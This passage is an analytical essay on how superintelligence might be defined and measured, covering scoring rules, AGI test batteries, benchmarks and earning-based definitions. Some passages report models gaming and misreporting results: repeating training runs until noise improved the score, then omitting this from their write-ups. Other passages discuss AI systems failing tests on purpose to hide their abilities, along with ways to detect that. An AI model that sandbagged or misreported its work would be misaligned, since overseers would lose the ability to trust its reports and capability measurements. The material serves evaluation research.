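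Pablo and Leo's entry *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom's older distinction between weak and strong superintelligence, in *FAQ* (1998), explains the idea. He calls a sped-up human mind weak, and observes that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. A strong superintelligence might similarly have thoughts that no human could reach at any speed. Bostrom adds that the line between the two may not be clear-cut.

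According to *Superintelligence 5*, the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each can do as it is. Their indirect reach may be the same, because any of them could eventually build the others. Direct reach is the better guide for judging a particular system, because a system that could build a superintelligence in ten years is not yet one itself.

### Combining the results

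Real systems are far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. Genewein and colleagues expect even the first AGI to be superhuman in many ways. Anyone judging whether a system is superintelligent therefore needs a rule for turning mixed results into a verdict.

Take a system tested in ten domains, with human performance set at 1 in each. It scores 10 in nine of them and 0.5 in the last. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is

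$$\frac{9 \times 10 + 0.5}{10} = 9.05$$

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

$$\left(10^9 \times 0.5\right)^{1/10} \approx 7.4$$

The minimum is the worst score, 0.5. So the system is nine times as good as humans, seven times as good, or half as good, depending on the rule. These results differ more as the score in the weak domain falls.

| Score in the weak domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
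|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.05 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.01 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 9.00 | 5.0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 9.00 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean barely changes whether the system is mediocre or hopeless in its weak domain, so it is a poor match for "better at practically everything". The minimum matches Good's "all" exactly, since a system is better at everything only if its worst score is above human level. However, one badly designed test can decide the result, and adding more domains can lower the minimum but never raise it.

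Bostrom's "practically every" suggests counting the domains in which the system is far ahead. In this example, it is far ahead in 90% of them, which may or may not be enough to meet his definition. The count doesn't reflect how badly the system fails, and the arithmetic mean barely does.

The geometric mean falls between these extremes. It also ranks systems the same way whichever humans they are compared with, which helps when people disagree about the comparison group. Suppose system A scores 8 and 2 on two tests, while system B scores 4 and 5. If typical adults score 1 on both, A's arithmetic mean is 5 times the human level and B's is 4.5, so A leads. If experts score 4 and 1, A's mean relative to them is 2 and B's is 3, so B leads. With geometric means, B leads in both cases, because changing the baseline multiplies both systems' results by the same factor.

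No rule is right for every purpose. If a task needs all ten abilities at once, as running a hospital might, the weakest one can make the whole task fail. A weak domain matters much less if the system can hire someone for the work it does badly.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing a list of tasks by including all of them. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns this into a formula:

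$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The letter *π* stands for the agent, or more exactly the rule it uses to choose its actions. Each *μ* is an environment, made up of a world that responds to the agent and a goal expressed as rewards. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a weighted sum of its expected rewards across all the environments in *E*.

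The factor 2<sup>−*K*</sup> gives simple environments more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, while one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. Suppose agent A earns 1 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, while agent B earns 0.9 and 1. Counting only these two environments, A's intelligence is about 0.125 and B's is about 0.113. A scores higher even though B does ten times better in the complex environment.

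Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The weights matter because a very complex environment, such as running a country, counts for almost nothing in the sum, while the tasks that count most are too simple to be of much interest.

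The weights also depend on the programming language. An environment's shortest program may be longer in one language than in another, by up to the length of a program that translates between them. If that translator were 20 bits long, an environment's weight could change by a factor of about a million. Genewein and colleagues accept that this difference may matter in practice, though theorists often dismiss it as a constant that becomes irrelevant in the limit.

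Nobody can compute the formula exactly. The set *E* is infinite, and even a single *K*(*μ*) is hard to compute, because proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those may run for a very long time, and Turing showed that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning estimates approach the true value as computing time grows without limit. They conclude that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

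The theory still defines the top of the scale. Hutter's AIXI is a hypothetical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones a higher starting probability, updates those probabilities as it observes more and plans accordingly. By construction, no agent has a higher universal intelligence. AIXI can still lose in some environments, for example to a program specialised for a particular benchmark. It cannot be built, because it is not computable either.

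AIXI learns from experience throughout its existence, so Genewein and colleagues warn against comparing it with a trained language model. A fair comparison would be with the model's design and training method together. Universal intelligence therefore measures something different from an exam, which usually tests what a system can do after training.

Even a computable version would not fully define superintelligence. The formula specifies which tasks count and how to combine them, but it includes no comparison with humans, so it sets no threshold for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues accept this and use the measure only to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum from AGI through superintelligence to AIXI.

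### Levels and scales

Google DeepMind's earlier framework, *Levels of AGI*, separates breadth, the range of tasks a system can do, from performance, which it ranks against people. The higher performance levels correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the top level requires a system to outperform everyone. The framework defines superintelligence as a general system at the top level.

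Percentiles are easy to understand, but they don't show how far a system surpasses people. A system that was slightly better than the best human at each task would reach the top level, though it would not "greatly exceed" anyone. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard by using large groups of experts, rather than individual experts, as the comparison.

Chojecki's scale for autonomous AI, whose six gates for superintelligence include an economic one, also has a composite index with ten parts: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination with others, embodiment, accuracy of the system's world model, and economic throughput. The index combines them with a weighted geometric mean, so a severe weakness in one part lowers the overall score sharply even if the others are strong. This makes the choice of parts very important, because under a strict geometric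 mean, a system with no body that scored zero for embodiment would score zero overall, however well it reasoned.

The index also stops at 1. If a mark of 1 means matching a team of experts who score 80 on some test, a machine that scores 120 also gets a 1. The index can therefore show that a system has caught up with the experts but not how far it has passed them.

Chojecki's requirement for superintelligence fills this gap with a standardised margin over expert teams, which divides the machine's lead by how much the teams' scores typically vary. If expert teams average 80 with a standard deviation of 5, a machine that scores 95 leads by 3 standard deviations. This makes leads comparable across tests with different units, which "ten times better" often cannot do. However, the same lead also produces a larger margin when the teams' scores are similar. If their standard deviation were 15, the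 15-point lead would be only 1 standard deviation.

### The objection that humans are not general

All these schemes treat breadth as part of what makes a system superintelligent. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that the field should stop aiming for breadth. Their argument starts from the claim that human intelligence is not general.

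They argue that people see themselves as general because people cannot perceive the tasks beyond them. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the greatest chess player in history, yet it is not especially hard to write a program that plays much better. He is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, such as moving around and understanding what they see.

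Yampolskiy, who also denies that humans are general, quotes a thought experiment of LeCun's. A surgeon cuts the nerve fibres that carry signals from an infant's eyes to the brain, about a million for each eye, and reconnects them in a scrambled but fixed order. The signals would contain the same information as before, and a computer could in principle unscramble them. But LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

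Goldfeder and colleagues add an argument from the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no learning or optimisation method beats the others on average across all possible problems. A method can therefore do well on some problems only by doing worse on others. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes so well because its designers built it for that purpose, and they doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would do as well.

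Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that human brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

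Goldfeder and colleagues seem right on this narrow point, but the cognitive definition does not require humans to be general. It only requires a machine to do practically all the tasks on a list of human cognitive tasks far better than humans do. That list can be a tiny part of all possible tasks and still include science, law, teaching and war.

The No Free Lunch theorem also doesn't rule out a machine that is better than people at what people do, only a method that is best at everything imaginable. The theorem applies when every possible problem is equally likely, including vast numbers with no pattern. François Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes, points out that the problems worth solving in our universe are not distributed that way. Legg and Hutter's weighting isn't uniform either, which is why AIXI can have the best average performance.

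Defenders of generality can also accept the argument about resources, which implies that a specialist will usually beat a generalist built with the same resources. They can accept it because the cognitive definition compares machines with humans, not with the best specialised machine. A general system could predict protein shapes less accurately than AlphaFold and still do it far better than any biologist working by hand. The definition also doesn't require the system to use a single method. Bostrom's wording leaves open how the system is built, so a thousand specialists behind one program that chose between them could qualify. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves suggest combining specialists where a job needs several.

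Their alternative is nearly as broad as the definitions they reject. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. The main change is the focus on what a system can learn to do rather than what it can do now, which they would measure by how quickly it learns. This makes testing more practical, because a tester can invent a new task instead of trying to list every existing one. But they leave "useful" undefined, and the definition sets no deadline for learning. One system might take ten minutes to master an unfamiliar card game and another ten months, but both would eventually outplay every human.

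## Testing for superiority across cognitive tasks

To test whether a machine is superintelligent under the cognitive definition, the tester chooses a set of abilities, measures how well people do on each, gives the machine the same tasks under equal conditions, and combines the scores into a verdict. One of the most detailed published examples is a test for AGI, a lower standard than superintelligence that requires the same steps.

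### A battery from the psychology of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) takes its list of cognitive abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory over a century by giving people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another, so both count as measures of the same broad ability. Because the divisions between abilities come from data, it is harder to draw them in a way that favours a particular system.

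The theory has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six, including smell, touch and bodily movement, and turned the rest into ten domains worth 10% each. A total of 100% means a system matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
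|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
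| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The battery is a list of tasks, and graders choose their own questions for each one, using the best tests available at the time. They then decide whether the system can do the task. This keeps the battery from going out of date, but two graders can give the same system different scores.

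The theory describes how abilities group together in people, and they may not group the same way in machines. A person who can answer detailed questions about a long report usually remembers some of it the next day. But GPT-5 got full marks for reading and none for storing new memories.

The weights are also debatable. For example, moving a pointer is worth 1%, half as much as calculus. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the battery with taking its domains from a theory its designers cannot revise, but points out that they still chose the weights, the way to adapt human tests, the memory conditions and the rule for combining scores. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives sensing and movement half the total weight. A system with no body and perfect scores in everything else would get 50% on that scale but could get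 100% on the one used by Hendrycks and colleagues.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the ten scores can hide a serious weakness. In *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), Reynolds doubts that a system that cannot retain anything between sessions could be generally intelligent, whatever its total score. A geometric mean would reduce GPT-5's score from 57% to zero because the model scored zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

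How scores are combined can reverse a ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. A different index, in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), puts Astra 5 points behind Fable 5.1. Astra is better at mathematics and Fable 5.1 at software engineering, so their overall ranking depends partly on how much weight each subject gets.

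The battery's scores are now mainly of historical interest, because in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models might no longer score zero for memory storage. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the first models to get much better at a board game by playing it ten times. That is a form of learning from experience, but it doesn't show that a model would remember a customer's address the next day.

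To turn the battery into a test for superintelligence, the tester would have to replace the well-educated adult with the best experts in each domain as the standard of comparison, and remove the upper limit on scores. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so the battery cannot measure any later progress in that domain.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

AI models now solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The conjecture states that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, one can choose closed loops that together use every link exactly twice.

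The fluid-flow proof that OpenAI published in September 2026 shows why testers must track which system did what. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra found the proof, and that Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The result is strong evidence about the internal model, but testers cannot credit Astra with the discovery.

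AI has improved quickly on FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, has research-level problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, Astra had reached 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

Tier 4 has therefore reached saturation, meaning that scores are so high that the test no longer separates systems. Near the top, small differences may reflect mistakes in the test. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, cites ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures in which about 6% of the validation labels are wrong or ambiguous. A system that scored 99% would have to match some of the mistakes. Saturation also hides how far an ability extends, just as a times-table test cannot distinguish a bright child from a professor.

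In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham describes an Epoch AI test made up of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, using Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. A solution would go beyond what any human had published. But some problems stay open mainly because few mathematicians work on them, so how impressive a solution was would depend on how hard people had tried to find one.

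ARC-AGI-3 is less like schoolwork. It puts a player in an unfamiliar two-dimensional game with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the second setup.

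Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it can learn simple games more efficiently than a typical person. But to meet the cognitive definition, it would have to outperform the best people by a large margin.

### Inventing a method, judging proposals and admitting ignorance

Models have done much worse at some research tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way of training language models. The new method had to work as well as one in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

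Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training and some of the gain came from inflated results. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after correcting for both. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, then reported that score. Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

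This is only one task, and the comparison was demanding. The human method had worked well enough to publish, and many capable researchers with the same budget would probably have failed to match it. But a system that met the cognitive definition should have succeeded.

Models also have trouble judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. To establish the right answers, experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussions. It rose to 77% afterwards, counting only confident judgements and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

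The best model, Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error was about 10 percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from chance and well below 77%. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, so part of its difficulty may be in comparing two answers to the same question.

Guessing is another weakness, because a user who can't tell a model's guesses from its knowledge has to check everything. Hendrycks and colleagues test for it with questions that have no true answer, such as what strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, which never took place. GPT-5 got none of the 4% available for avoiding such inventions. Newer models may do better. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the gaps in Fable 5.2's abilities are no longer a matter of simple errors or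 invented facts, but this is one user's judgement rather than a measured rate.

### Why high scores cannot establish "every task"

Testers need to mark many answers with little effort, so they favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticises existing tests of AI research for being limited to narrow, verifiable tasks. Developers also find it easiest to train models on such tasks, because a program can mark each attempt. Models therefore tend to improve fastest at the kind of work that tests cover best, and their scores make them look more capable at other work than they are.

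Tests also start from what people already do, and even a battery built on a century of psychology can miss abilities that all adults share. Psychologists identified the broad abilities by studying differences between people, a method that doesn't reveal a skill nearly everyone has to the same degree. Nobody would have thought to include a question about such a skill, so the test would not show that a machine lacked it.

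Training data can contain the answers to a test, or something very close to them. Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method, but GPT-6 Astra's training data probably included the human researchers' paper on that method, so the test did not measure Astra's ability to invent. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the researchers' method without mentioning it, and it searched the code for the method's abbreviation. Its result still fell short of the original.

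Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions to catch models that have memorised answers. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a similar test from Google DeepMind that repeats simple questions with slight variations. Repetition can also reveal unreliability that an average score doesn't show. A model with a 95% chance of answering each version correctly will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, if its errors are independent.

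The test setup can change a score as much as a new model does. In July 2026, OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by turning on two settings that let the model keep its reasoning and compress long conversations. The Decoder reports a new score of 38.3%, which moved Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. François Chollet, who devised the test, accepted such settings if they were available to all users, had not been developed for the test, and came with a clear report of the costs.

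Chollet's rule is reasonable for comparing models. When comparing a model with people, it also seems fair to let the model keep its reasoning, since human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Other differences are harder to equalise. Astra's run with the standard setup cost about $26,000, and a tester would have to decide whether to give human players a similar budget, perhaps to hire a team.

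Test results also depend on how the test is scored. METR runs models on software tasks of different lengths to estimate how long a task they can complete. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on its scoring choices. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

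### Judging work beyond the examiner's competence

Testing a machine far better than every human would mean marking work that no human could have produced. The programmer Steve Yegge's slogan for this problem is "Superhuman means unverifiable." *Relative Superintelligence* (Pesce, 2026) borrows his term "discernment horizon" for the hardest answer a person can judge.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so the slogan is too strong. Nobody knows a practical way to find the prime factors of some 600-digit numbers with an ordinary computer, but such a computer can check a proposed answer almost instantly by multiplying the factors together. The useful question is which kinds of superhuman work can be checked this way.

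| Check | What the examiner has to understand | Usual delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The exact statement of the theorem | Seconds to hours | Whether the theorem matters |
| Later events | The question and its outcome | Days to decades | What would have happened otherwise |
| Physical results | The experiment and its measurements | Hours to years | Effects that nobody measured |

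Formal proof is the most reliable of these. Lean can check a proof that no mathematician understands, because it only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The examiner still has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians intended, since leaving out one condition can make a hard problem trivial. This method works for mathematics and some properties of software, but very little else.

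An examiner can score predictions against outcomes without assessing the reasoning behind them. If a machine gives probabilities for a thousand future events and its forecasts are more accurate than those of the best human forecasters on the same questions, it has shown better judgement about those events. The method needs many similar questions to rule out luck, and it cannot test most advice, because nobody can observe what the alternative would have led to. If a government follows a machine's plan and avoids a war, for example, nobody can check whether a different plan would have caused one.

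Researchers sometimes replace the outcome they care about with one they can count. *TastyBench* tests research judgement by asking models to predict how quickly papers will gather citations. Leading models did badly. The researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure. This is plausible, because a paper on a fashionable subject can collect citations quickly without contributing much, so a model might master the test by learning only what is fashionable.

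Physical results can show that a design works even if nobody understands why. A chemist can test a new battery without following the calculations behind it, and a clinical trial can show that a drug helps patients. But trials can take years, and some designs would be too dangerous to try. An earning test, like a physical test, lets an examiner judge the outcome without understanding the method.

None of these checks works well for moral judgement, philosophy, literary quality or strategy in one-off situations. People's opinions cannot establish that a machine is better than they are in these areas. The same limit applies to TASTE, where a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them when they were wrong. If readers voted on novels, a system might win by learning to please them.

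AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, supports research on assessing AI where expertise, cost or time limits human judgement. One option is to have another AI system check the work. Pesce objects that only a greater superintelligence could check a superintelligence in every field, and people could not verify that one either. The objection is convincing for fields without an independent check. These include general wisdom and social skills, which are explicitly part of Bostrom's 1998 definition.

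### How large a gap "virtually all" allows

Defenders of the cognitive definition can reply that nobody has to test every task. Bostrom's 2014 wording requires superiority in "virtually all domains of interest", so a system could qualify despite a few weaknesses or untestable abilities.

This makes the definition much easier to test. Suppose a tester draws 100 tasks at random from an agreed list, and the system is far better than the best humans at all of them. If it were that good at only 97% of the list, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 100 tasks, because 0.97<sup>100</sup> is about 0.048. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the system falls short on no more than 3% of the list. Reducing that figure to 1% takes about 300 tasks, and 0.1% takes about 3,000, but showing that the system is far better at every task requires testing the whole list.

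The calculation depends on random sampling, but benchmark tasks are not chosen at random. If 20% of the tasks on the list have no reliable check, the tester will leave them out, and even a perfect record on thousands of others will provide no evidence about that 20%. Because the definition requires superiority only on "virtually all" tasks, testers can ignore a small untestable share, but 20% is too large.

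The share of tasks is also a poor measure of how much a gap matters. Memory storage is one domain in ten, yet a system without it would struggle with any job that requires weeks of accumulated experience. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers compensate by giving models very long documents to read each time, which takes a lot of computation and stops working as the material grows. A tester can set complete tasks and let the system work around its weaknesses, so that a missing ability counts as a gap only in the tasks where the workaround fails.

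Some small gaps in ability would matter a lot for a particular purpose. Choosing which research to pursue is a tiny part of what people do, but a machine that was bad at it might be unable to start the chain of improvements that Good predicted, because it would keep working on the wrong designs.

Current models fall far enough short that this decision is easy. Mollick's fairly lenient definition of AGI requires a system to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. He judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there, but still well below human ability at some important part of many tasks. Hong likewise found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A system with weaknesses in so many ordinary tasks fails even a generous reading of "virtually all", regardless of how many theorems it has proved.

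## Where the two definitions disagree

A system could meet one definition years before the other, or never meet the other at all. The table gives five cases. In all but the first, the system is by assumption far better than the best humans at practically every cognitive task. The earning definition has two columns, one for whether the system can earn the money, which is all the definition requires, and one for whether it did, which is what an earning test records.

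| System | Has earned the money | Could earn the money | Cognitive definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trading program with no other skills | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| A system that only answers questions | No | Only if a person acts on its answers | Meets it |
| An agent whose owner forbids it to trade or sell | No | Yes, with permission | Meets it |
| An agent with no goal that money serves | No | Yes, with a reason to | Meets it |
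| A system that fails tests on purpose | No | Yes | Meets it, despite low scores |

### Savants

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, calls a computing system a savant if it greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains. A pocket calculator, a program that predicts protein shapes, and the trading program in the table are all savants. The Medallion fund's software would be one too if it no longer needed the fund's staff.

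A defender of the earning definition could exclude savants by requiring profits from several unrelated businesses, such as a shop, a translation agency and a trading account. But the tester would then have to choose a list of tasks, and avoiding such a list was one of the earning definition's main attractions.

### Ability that earns nothing

An earning test measures a system's tools and permissions as well as its thinking. If a shopkeeper asks the question-answering system what to sell, follows its advice and makes $1 million, that money does not count under the earning definition. If an engineer then connects the same system to a bank account and a web browser, it may pass the test within months, although its thinking has not changed.

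Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, follows the psychologist John Carroll in treating ability as the potential to do something given sufficient motivation and opportunity. By this standard, the forbidden agent and the agent with no use for money are both able to earn it. A tester can supply the opportunity by lifting the ban for the length of the trial. Motivation is harder to supply. An agent that follows instructions will pursue money if told to, but one that cares little about instructions may do badly for reasons unrelated to ability.

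A milder version of this problem already occurs in Million-Bench. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing, partly because it refused to accept websites' terms of service and partly because its commercial skill was limited. Nobody knows how much each factor contributed.

### Failing on purpose

If a law delayed the release of any model that passed a certain exam, a model that could pursue its goals only after release would have a reason to fail the exam. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that everyone would know if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" existed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, agrees unless the systems are capable and misaligned enough to disguise their abilities, or a laboratory keeps them secret.

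If a system may be failing on purpose, a failed test reveals much less about its ability than a pass. A pass still shows ability because a system cannot fake, for example, the correct factors of a huge number. Clumsy attempts to fail are easy to spot because they score far below chance. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, and the chance of getting 10 or fewer is under one in a thousand. A system that scores 10 probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. This check would not catch a system that aimed for the score of last year's model. The tester could then train it briefly on correct solutions and see whether its score rises by more than so little training could explain.

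A system can hide deliberate failure more easily on an earning test than on a cognitive test, because honest attempts to earn money often lose it too, as all 15 businesses in Million-Bench did. A system could also do badly in the official trial while earning money through an account the tester doesn't know about.

### Income and test scores among humans

The two definitions would tend to agree if the highest earners were also the best thinkers, but among people, intelligence and income are only weakly correlated. Macmillan's *Smart and rich?* describes a study by Jay Zagorsky that followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years and found a correlation of 0.30 between intelligence scores and later income. *Childhood Cognitive Ability Predicts Adult Financial Well-Being* reports a correlation of 0.24 between intelligence at age 10 and monthly income 43 years later. Squaring these correlations shows that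 intelligence scores account for 9% of the variation in income in the first study and about 6% in the second.

Economists often express the link between intelligence and earnings as extra pay per IQ point. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, a review of such estimates, gives a typical figure of about 2% more annual pay per point. At that rate, 15 points, or one standard deviation, would raise pay by about 35%, and a tenfold difference in pay would require 116 points, far more than separates most rich people from their employees. In one estimate the review cites, education accounts for 72% of the effect. Brighter people tend to get better qualifications, which lead to better jobs, but an AI agent doesn't follow that path.

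Earning definitions concern unusually large sums, so the top of the income scale matters most. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test of cognitive ability. Wages and scores were strongly related overall, but above €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, which roughly one man in six reaches. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2% (Linköping University, 2023).

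Luck could produce this pattern. If 10% of 100 brilliant people get rich, and 1% of 10,000 fairly able people do, then 100 of the 110 rich people are only fairly able, even though brilliance makes getting rich ten times as likely. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a mathematical model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which early success also makes later success more likely. If this feedback is strong enough, the most successful people in the model are on average less skilled than those slightly below them.

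The Swedish plateau may not be general. The University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that the study covered only men in one country and only cognitive skills. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found no plateau among more than 350,000 men in Finland and as many in Norway. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation above median earners, and ability rose fastest near the top.

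In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, an earlier draft on the Finnish data, Terviö (2023) could not explain the difference from Sweden. The two countries' records may separate wages from investment income differently. Some future top earners in Sweden may also have made little effort on the test, which would be a human form of deliberate underperformance.

This disagreement matters less for judging machines than it seems to. Even in Finland, the average top earner scored only at about the 80th percentile. In the Nordic studies, a very high income is good evidence of above-average ability but poor evidence of exceptional ability. Inferring high income from high ability is even less reliable. In Finland and Norway, almost no top earners had the lowest scores, but some men with high scores earned very little.

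Chief executives' high incomes depend on much besides cognitive ability. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used military test data on 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 0.1% for income but only the top 17% for cognitive ability. The best predictor of becoming a chief executive was an interviewer's rating of qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Together, that rating, cognitive ability and height explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received.

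Investing gives a more direct comparison, because investors don't need an employer to choose them. *IQ and Stock Market Trading* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2011) matched Finnish men's IQ scores with almost eight years of their share trading. Men with high scores earned returns at least 2 percentage points a year higher than men with below-average scores and similar wealth. The high scorers were also less prone to sell winning shares while holding on to losing ones. If $100,000 grows at 9% a year instead of 7%, the difference after ten years is about $40,000. That advantage is worthwhile, but far too small to turn $100,000 into $1 million in months.

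### Why machines may differ

All these studies compare people with one another, and human minds vary little compared with the possible range of machines. A correlation of 0.3 among humans doesn't show that a mind far outside the human range would earn only slightly more. A high-earning machine may also lack abilities that a high-earning person almost certainly has. For example, a machine that is good only at trading may be unable to follow a simple conversation.

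Copying weakens the relation further. A person can sell perhaps 2,000 hours of work a year, so getting rich usually means earning a lot per hour or employing other people. An AI agent doesn't have this limit. Suppose an agent does clerical work and earns $5 an hour after computing costs. One copy running day and night makes about $44,000 a year, and 23 copies make $1 million. The agent would pass an annual earning test while doing only work that a competent clerk could do.

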